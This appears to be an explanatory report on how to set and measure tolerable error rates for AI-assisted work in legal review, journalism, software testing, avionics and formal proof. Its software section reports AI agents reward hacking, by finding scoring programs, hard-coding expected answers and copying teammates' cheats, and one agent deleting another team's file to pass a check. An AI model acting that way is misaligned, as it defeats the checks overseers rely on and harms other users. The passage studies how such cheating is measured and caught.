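Many lawyers would rather defend a review as reasonable than promise a specific recall, partly because of cost. If reading a document costs $1, finding the remaining 400 or so relevant documents in the company's discard pile would cost about $100,000, or $250 each. That may be worth it in a billion-dollar lawsuit but not in a $50,000 dispute, so the same recall could be too low in one case and more than enough in the other.

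Recall also counts every relevant document equally, even though missing a single email admitting fraud does more harm than missing 400 copies of a newsletter. When relevant documents are rare, proving that recall is high can cost more than the search itself.

The counterargument is that the other side can't easily test whether a search was "reasonable", because it sees only the documents it received and not the ones that were discarded. A description of careful procedures doesn't show whether they worked. Williams makes a similar complaint about legal AI in general, saying that institutions ask for training, policies and human review because they have no error rates. Courts do expect some proof. Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022) quotes a 2008 ruling that a party must be ready to explain its search method and show that it was appropriate and properly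 implemented. But without a recall estimate, the other side has little to check that explanation against.

The reply seems stronger as an argument for measuring recall than for imposing the same minimum in every case. A party can report its estimate with the full range, and a judge can still decide that 70% is enough given the cost of finding more. The party can also hand over the relevant documents from the elusion sample, so that the other side can see what kind of material the search missed. But there are only six of these documents, so even if none of them matters to the case, up to 39% of all the missed documents could still be important, at 95% confidence. If the company missed 400, more than 150 could be important.

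## Journalism: quotations, facts and corrections

Newsrooms rarely state how many errors they will tolerate. As with citations in a court filing, the norm is to verify every claim before publication. If an error gets through, the newsroom is supposed to publish a correction, but surveys of people quoted in news stories suggest that newspapers correct very few of their errors.

### Newsroom rules on AI

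The Associated Press revised its AI guidelines in July 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that AP journalists may use AI for tasks such as translation, transcription and headlines, but that "all AI outputs must be reviewed by a journalist". The Guardian has allowed a few similar uses since March 2026, subject to human oversight and explicit permission, according to State of Digital Publishing. Zach Seward, who directs AI work at the New York Times, reminds staff to "never trust output from an LLM" (quoted in AllSides). The paper still had to correct an article by its Canada bureau chief in May 2026 over a quotation that AI had made up, as Arab News reported in *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026).

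Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) promises readers that "we strive to verify anything created with generative AI that you see". It makes an exception for tools such as chatbots, whose answers reach readers without prior review, but requires safeguards and regular monitoring by editors. The clause doesn't set an error rate at which editors should switch the tool off. Such omissions are common. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* found that policies tend to emphasise principles and seldom give practical guidance.

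### The Washington Post's AI podcast

In December 2025, the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which turns its articles into audio briefings tailored to each app user. One language model turns an article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud, the Post's head of product told Chappell (2025) in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*.

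The news site Semafor obtained the results of the Post's internal tests, which Tani (2025) describes in *‘Iterate through’*. Testers passed or failed each script, and those from the newsroom took this to mean publishable or not publishable. When in doubt, they had to fail the script "as a precaution". In three rounds of tests, between 68% and 84% of scripts failed. The reviewers concluded that "further small prompt changes are unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk. The product review team still recommended the launch, planning to work with the newsroom to fix the remaining problems and to label the tool as a work in progress that could make errors.

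Staff found multiple errors within 48 hours of the launch, according to Tani's earlier report, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025). The errors included mispronunciations, invented quotations, quotations attributed to the wrong person, and a source's opinion presented as the paper's own position. One editor wrote that the Post should pull the tool immediately. The staff union noted that the paper corrects errors in its stories, and asked why the paper would support technology "held to a different, lower standard".

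A spokesperson answered that the podcast was in beta, and that companies build digital products by releasing a test version and fully launching it only if customers like it. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the Post planned to continue.

The failure rate isn't a good estimate of how many scripts contained a serious error. The Post wanted a comprehensive list of problems, so it told testers to accept false alarms. Semafor doesn't report how many scripts the testers read or how the Post chose them. But strict marking is unlikely to explain the whole result. Even if half of the failed scripts were fine, 34% to 42% of all scripts would have been unfit to publish. For the true rate to be 5%, more than nine in ten of the failures would have to be false alarms.

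The failure rate per episode may have been even higher. Suppose the testers marked scripts for single articles, 68% of those scripts failed, and the failures were independent. Then all three scripts in a three-script episode would pass only about 3% of the time.

A limit on failed scripts would have had to be at least 68% to allow this launch, so it seems more likely that the Post had no limit. The product team also scored the podcast on factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the voices and how engaging it was, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. If the team combined these into one score, a high mark for engagement could offset the marks lost for an invented quotation.

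Testing a product in use makes sense when errors do little harm and users notice them. The podcast's listeners have no reason to doubt a fluent quotation, so success with customers is weak evidence of accuracy. The app advises listeners to check the podcast against the articles, but people who want to listen to the news are unlikely to do that. The Post also planned to promote the podcast to subscribers and readers through app notifications, so the trial wasn't small. A trial limited to staff would have found the same errors without exposing the public to them.

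The Post doesn't seem to have published a later failure rate. In February 2026, it laid off more than 300 of its 800 newsroom staff and "all but eliminated" its audio department, according to Podnews' *'Post Reports' cancelled amid massive layoffs*. The cuts left fewer people who could check audio, although the reports don't link the layoffs to the AI podcast.

### AI assistants' answers about the news

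The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest international tests of AI on news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked four AI assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. A total of 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact. On each point, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

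They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least some issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The assistants differed widely:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant quotation issue, among answers with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
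| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34% instead of 45%. On accuracy alone, all four were between 18% and 22%.

In one answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity got three quotations wrong. Two seemed to be invented. In the third, it changed a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". The meaning is similar, but a newspaper could not present the second phrase as a quotation.

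The 45% applies to these questions, which weren't a random sample of what people ask. The organisers started with popular searches and chose questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something. They didn't select for difficulty, and they expected fewer fast-moving stories than in an earlier BBC study. The share of answers with significant issues other than sourcing still varied by question, from 9% for one about the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about a trade war.

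Each question produced about 90 answers, so the study is less informative about other questions than its size suggests. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.05, the 2,709 answers are about as informative as 500 answers to different questions.

The journalists also asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which most users wouldn't do. They didn't know which assistant had written an answer, but they were judging how products that compete for their audience had handled their work. Project teams then checked every significant issue for clear evidence, which should have removed false alarms but wouldn't have caught errors the journalists had missed.

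The results are also old, because the broadcasters used free versions of the assistants from May and June 2025, including GPT-4o. Assistants were already improving by then. In the BBC's share of the tests, the proportion of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, although the questions and product versions had changed too.

The EBU wanted to repeat the study regularly, but no 2026 repeat seems to have appeared. Coverage of an EBU event in July still used the 2025 figures (Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Two other tests from 2026 are more encouraging. In one, by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle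 foreign propaganda*).

In the other test, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact marked chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions over ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports reliable answers to many of the questions, but also outdated information, and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. Neither test used the EBU's questions or marking, so they can't show how far the EBU's 45% figure has fallen.

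### How often human journalists make errors

The best-known error rates for human journalists come from surveys of people named in their stories. In a survey published in 2005, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers to a source named in each one. The 3,287 who replied found factual errors in 48% of the stories (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012, *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*). They reported misquotations in 21% of stories, wrong headlines in 15% and wrong numbers in 13%. They considered most errors fairly minor, with an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

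When Maier also counted "subjective" errors, such as missing information or exaggeration, the rate rose to 61%. Stray, who writes about computing and journalism, lists seven earlier US surveys going back to 1936, which found error rates from 41% to 60%.

Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey in 2008 and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones. Only 15% of the Italian sources replied, so the true rate for that sample could be anywhere from 8% to 93%. For the US sample, where 68% replied, the range is 33% to 64%. An Irish study from 2009 checked 54 newspaper items independently and found errors in 29 (54%). These seem to be the newest comparable figures, so they may not describe today's newsrooms.

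Maier's 48% and the EBU's 45% are based on different definitions of error, so they don't show that AI assistants are about as accurate as newspapers. Maier counted even a misspelt name as an error, while the EBU's figure includes only significant problems, many of them missing or irrelevant links. Even for quotations, the comparison depends on how strictly the journalists marked the AI answers. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them and 40% had at least some problem, which puts the newspapers' 21% between the two.

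### Reported, corrected and caught errors

A newspaper's published corrections would suggest a far lower error rate than its sources report. In a later study, described by Slate, Maier followed 3,600 stories from ten US newspapers. About 69% of the sources replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers corrected 23 of those stories. Of all the stories with replies, sources therefore reported errors in about 49%, and the papers corrected 0.9%.

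Maier reports in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that only about one source in ten in the surveys told the newspaper about an error. Although 130 sources said they had reported an error, only four corrections followed.

A paper that publishes more corrections may simply be better at finding its errors. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine in 2004, and Slate's columnist credits the increase to the paper asking readers to report mistakes. When NPR adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years.

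Sources can also misjudge accuracy. They know their own name and what they meant to say, but they may regret an accurate quotation, and they can't check the parts of the story that came from other people. Earlier research found that reporters often disagreed with sources about what was an error. Sources were also more lenient towards reporters they knew.

Fact-checkers who work before publication find the most errors, because they see drafts that readers never do. One issue of the German magazine Der Spiegel needed 1,153 corrections, according to a 2008 university paper cited by Digiday. Helfand admits in an article about the New Yorker's fact-checkers that the submitted draft had 79 errors. These are counts of errors removed before publication, so they can't be compared with the share of published stories that contain an error. The work also takes many people. Der Spiegel had about 80 full-time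 fact-checking and research staff when Silverman interviewed members of the department in 2010.

Stray suggests that newsrooms estimate their error rate by continuously checking a random sample of published stories. For a newsroom that checks 60 of its 1,000 stories a month, Stray puts the margin of error at about 10 percentage points, though the usual formula gives about 12 when half the stories contain errors. That is too imprecise to judge a single month, but it would show a large improvement over a year. The newsroom could also compare its estimate with the number of corrections to see what share of its errors it fixes.

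### What to check individually and what to sample

A reporter can compare a quotation with the recording, a name with a document and a figure with the original table. An article usually contains few enough of these to check them all, and a single error, such as an invented quotation, can harm an identifiable person even if the AI's average error rate is low.

Even work produced in bulk can sometimes be checked in full, as with the Post's podcast. Every quotation in a script is supposed to come from a Post article, so ordinary software could search Post articles for the exact words and block any script with a quotation that doesn't appear in them. This would catch most invented quotations, but not a real one attributed to the wrong person.

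Sampling is more useful when AI sorts material for reporters. The Financial Times used AI to categorise 10,800 complaints from Tesla customers, according to Digiday's *From fringe to frontline*. Suppose an AI tags 2,000 of 10,800 complaints as being about sudden braking. A reporter checks a random 200 of those and finds that 180 are right, then checks 200 of the other 8,800 and finds 4 that the AI missed:

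- 90% of 2,000 gives 1,800 correctly tagged complaints.
- 2% of 8,800 gives 176 missed ones.

The estimated total is 1,976, with a 95% range of roughly 1,830 to 2,250. The reporter can safely write "about 2,000" even though the AI probably put 376 complaints in the wrong group, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The reporter still has to read any complaint before describing it in the article.

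The Financial Times also used image recognition on 36,000 pictures to look for missing Ukrainian children on Russian adoption sites. For work like this, someone has to confirm every match, because a false one could give a family the wrong child's location. As in document review, if there were only a few children to find, checking a sample of the rejected pictures gives a poor estimate of how many the software missed.

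Transcripts of archived interviews need two kinds of check: one of a sample, and one of each quotation to be printed. If one word in 50 is wrong, reporters can still find most interviews by searching for a topic, and they can confirm from a sample that the transcripts are accurate enough for this. But if the errors are independent, a 20-word quotation has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one, so the reporter should check the quotation against the recording before printing it.

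## Software: tests, code review and formal proof

A newsroom can use software to search every podcast script for invented quotations. Programmers can automate much more of their checking, because a computer can run code and compare the result with the right answer. Many teams run thousands of these tests on every change before anyone reads it. Each extra test costs almost nothing, so under the break-even rule there is no reason to test only a sample of the changes.

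But each test tries only a few inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 585 years to try them all. The tests are therefore a sample too, but not a random one, because someone chose the inputs that seemed important. A thousand passed tests don't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, as a thousand correct results on inputs drawn at random from real use would. People still have to read some of the changes that passed to estimate how many are wrong.

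### Changes that pass their tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers decide what goes into an open-source project. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 had tried to fix real problems in three projects, and 265 of the changes had passed the automated tests for the fix. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

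The reviewers' acceptance rate was only a third to a half of the tests' pass rate. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the project or didn't solve the problem.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR concludes that about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not be accepted. The adjustment is rough, because with only 47 changes the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. But the gap was similar when METR counted a change as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met.

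Newer models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. As with AI scribes, the result also depends on what counts as an error. A company that only needs a script to work once may not care about the project's conventions.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI notes that the tests in open-source projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change and not every valid solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one.

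A test written along with a fix may not show that the fix works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to make programs faster and reports that 9 of 30 accepted changes either made no significant improvement on the main task or slowed it down. In most of the accepted fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them didn't show that the code had become faster. Reviewers could have timed both versions, but they asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejected changes.

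Reviewers seem to know that passing automated tests isn't enough. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed the tests. For changes that only reorganise existing code, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. Experienced reviewers didn't differ significantly from newer ones.

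### Security flaws

Most tests check that a program does what its users want, but few check what happens when someone attacks it. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents feature requests from real projects. One agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. About five in six of its working solutions therefore had a security flaw.

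The researchers chose requests that had previously led human programmers to write vulnerable code, so the share for ordinary requests is probably lower. The model is also more than a year old. Still, a team that tested only whether the code worked would have accepted most of these flaws.

The reasons maintainers give for rejecting code are a poor substitute for such a measurement. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that most rejected AI-written security changes had received no feedback or had gone inactive. Failed or missing tests accounted for 4.1% of rejections, and open distrust of AI-written code for 1.8%. These figures describe how maintainers handle changes and don't include flaws that nobody noticed.

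### Errors shaped to pass the check

Some wrong code passes its tests because the AI tried to pass the tests rather than do the task. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines this *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In the cases described in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models looked for the scoring program, searched online for existing solutions, or wrote the expected answers directly into the code. AISI calls this cheating, without necessarily implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

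How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models, rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A check that measured only free space would have passed one run in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

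These rates may not carry over to a company's own work, because 25 scenarios are a small sample of what people ask agents to do. The uncertainty is large even for the scenarios tested. Faisal reports an estimate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

Cheating makes an estimate of the remaining errors too low. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes, 100 of them are wrong, and the tests catch 90% of ordinary mistakes but no cheats:

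| | No cheats | 40 of the 100 are cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes the tests catch | 90 | 54 |
| Changes that pass | 910 | 946 |
| Wrong changes among those that pass | 10 (1.1%) | 46 (4.9%) |

The team may have measured the 90% by planting ordinary bugs in the code and counting how many the tests found, a method called *mutation testing*. When the team sees 54 failures, it will divide by 0.9 and conclude that there were 60 wrong changes and that 6 got through, when in fact 46 did. More cheating means the tests catch fewer errors, which makes the work look better.

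Hiding some of the tests from the agent helps, for the same reason that a company should draw its sample after the model has finished the summaries. People should also read a random sample of the changes that passed and compare the code with the original request, because rerunning the tests would only repeat the same result. Efroni's approach is closer to planted errors, since it builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that software can count how often an agent takes one.

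Cheats can also spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

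Checking a few changes from each of many teams is therefore better than checking many changes from a few teams, as with outputs that share a template. If the reviewer finds that a team cheated once, they should check all of that team's work, including tasks it did later.

### Error budgets for online services

Online services usually have an explicit limit on failure. A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for 0.1% of the time, which is 43 minutes in 30 days. Google's engineers popularised the name *error budget* for this allowance. The team can keep releasing changes until it has used up the budget, and then it stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

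| Availability target | Failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

An error budget limits the total harm from bad changes, so the acceptable error rate depends on how quickly the team can undo a mistake. Suppose one AI-written change in 200 takes the whole service down. If each failure lasts ten minutes, a monthly budget of 43 minutes allows about four failures, or roughly 860 changes. If each lasts an hour, it allows only about 140 changes. A team can make more changes within the same budget by trying each one on 1% of users first. If the budget counts failed requests instead of minutes, a ten-minute failure for that 1% uses up about as much of it as a six-second failure for everyone.

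The team doesn't have to estimate this failure rate from a sample, because its servers can record every failed request. But they record only failures that a machine can detect. If a change makes the service charge some customers twice, every request may appear to succeed, and the double charges use none of the error budget. An error budget is a sensible limit for failures that are easy to notice and reverse. To catch silent errors, the company still needs to test the results and have people check a sample of them.

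### One failure in a billion hours

For systems whose failure could destroy an aircraft, regulators aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on ten thousand computers running in parallel. Any change to the software would arguably mean starting again.

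The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered and rejected two ways around it. The first is to record how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extend the trend. They show that this also requires far too much testing.

The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together on only one input in a billion. But if 1% of each version's failures come from inputs that make all three fail, they will fail together on at least one input in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. Testing can't establish that the failures are independent enough, because measuring a shared failure rate of one in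 a billion takes billions of trials. AI judges have the same weakness when they share mistakes.

Years of safe use are good evidence of a program's future reliability only if future use resembles past use. If nobody has used a program's maintenance mode in decades of operation, the record contains no evidence about that mode. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

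Certifiers therefore look at how the manufacturer developed the software. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, the manufacturer has to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For the most critical software, people other than the author must verify much of the work, and the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Engineers also add backup systems so that a single fault shouldn't cause a crash.

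All of this is evidence that the developers looked thoroughly for mistakes, but it doesn't measure a failure rate. Regulators accept it because they can't get direct evidence of the rate. It works less well if the requirements are wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software followed its design, which let it repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

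### A random check that finds an error anywhere

Some calculations have a structure that makes a few random checks almost as good as checking everything. The best-known example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's method for checking matrix multiplication, published in the 1970s.

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices *A* and *B* with *n* rows and *n* columns in the usual way, a computer needs about n³ multiplications. Suppose someone claims that the answer is *C*. Freivalds' algorithm checks this without redoing the work:

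1. Make a list *r* of *n* numbers, choosing 0 or 1 for each by a coin toss.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. If the two results differ, *C* is wrong. If they match, repeat with new coin tosses.

Each round takes at most about 3n² multiplications. A small example shows how an error can escape one round and not another:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], claimed C = [19 22; 43 51]

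Here a semicolon starts a new row, and the last number in *C* should be 50. If *r* = (1, 1), then *B* × *r* = (11, 15) and *A* × (11, 15) = (41, 93), but *C* × *r* = (41, 94), so the check finds the error. If *r* = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because it multiplies the column containing the error by 0.

A wrong answer never escapes more than half the time. To see why, let D = AB − C, which contains at least one number *d* that isn't zero. The error escapes only if every entry of D × r is zero. Take the row that contains *d*. Its entry in D × r is *d* times one of the coin tosses, plus a sum that depends on the other tosses. Whatever that sum is, changing the one toss from 0 to 1 changes the total by *d*, so at most one of the two outcomes can make the total zero. The chance of escaping is therefore at most 1/2 for one round and, with fresh tosses each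 time, at most

(1/2)^k = 2^(−k)

for *k* rounds. After 20 rounds, it is less than one in a million.

This limit holds wherever the error is, even if someone placed it to avoid detection, as long as they couldn't predict the coin tosses. If one number is wrong in a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an ordinary spot-check of 200 random entries has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including it. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' algorithm will almost certainly detect the error, using at most about 60 million multiplications instead of the billion needed to redo the calculation.

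The algorithm works because each round combines all the numbers in the table, so a single wrong number can affect the result. The complaint summaries aren't connected in this way, so a wrong refund in summary 3,812 doesn't change the other 4,999. Ordinary code is like the summaries. A program that miscalculates dates on 29 February may work on every other day, and testing those days won't reveal the mistake.

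Some records do have a weak version of this property. If the refunds in a batch should add up to a total the company already knows, any single wrong amount will change the sum. But two errors can cancel out, and checking the sum won't catch a missing injury.

### Proofs that a computer checks in full

A computer can check every step of a mathematical argument written in a suitable language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

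In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. If exactly one of the proof's 17 million lines contained a false step, a reader who checked 200 random lines would have about a 1 in 85,000 chance of finding it, and that step could invalidate the whole proof. Sampling was unnecessary, however, because every file could be checked. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that Lean's kernel accepted every one.

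The kernel is software and can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that people found many more bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

The usual protection against a bug in a proof checker is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't have the same bug. It is hard to test whether they do, as it is with voting programs on an aircraft. Breitner therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this checker, a second with a similar proof and several ordinary checkers all accepted Alpöge's work within about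 a day.

People still have to make sure that the computer checked the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A careless Lean version uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

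Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results. For about 38 of them (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code covered only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the computer had checked the main result.

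This part was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined that statement carefully. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Because the statement existed before the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

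Other theorems need much more reading. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Checking a random sample of those lines wouldn't be enough, because one wrong definition can change the theorem's meaning.

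Formal proof also works for ordinary programs, and it covers all 18 billion billion inputs to that two-number function. Again, someone has to state what the program should do. Suppose a team asks an AI for a program that sorts a list and requires a proof that the output is always in order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets this requirement. The team also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

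For sorting, those two requirements are enough. The company with the complaint summaries could likewise prove that its payment software never refunds more than a customer paid. But it has no formal definition of a summary that leaves out nothing important, so a person still has to compare the summary with the complaint.
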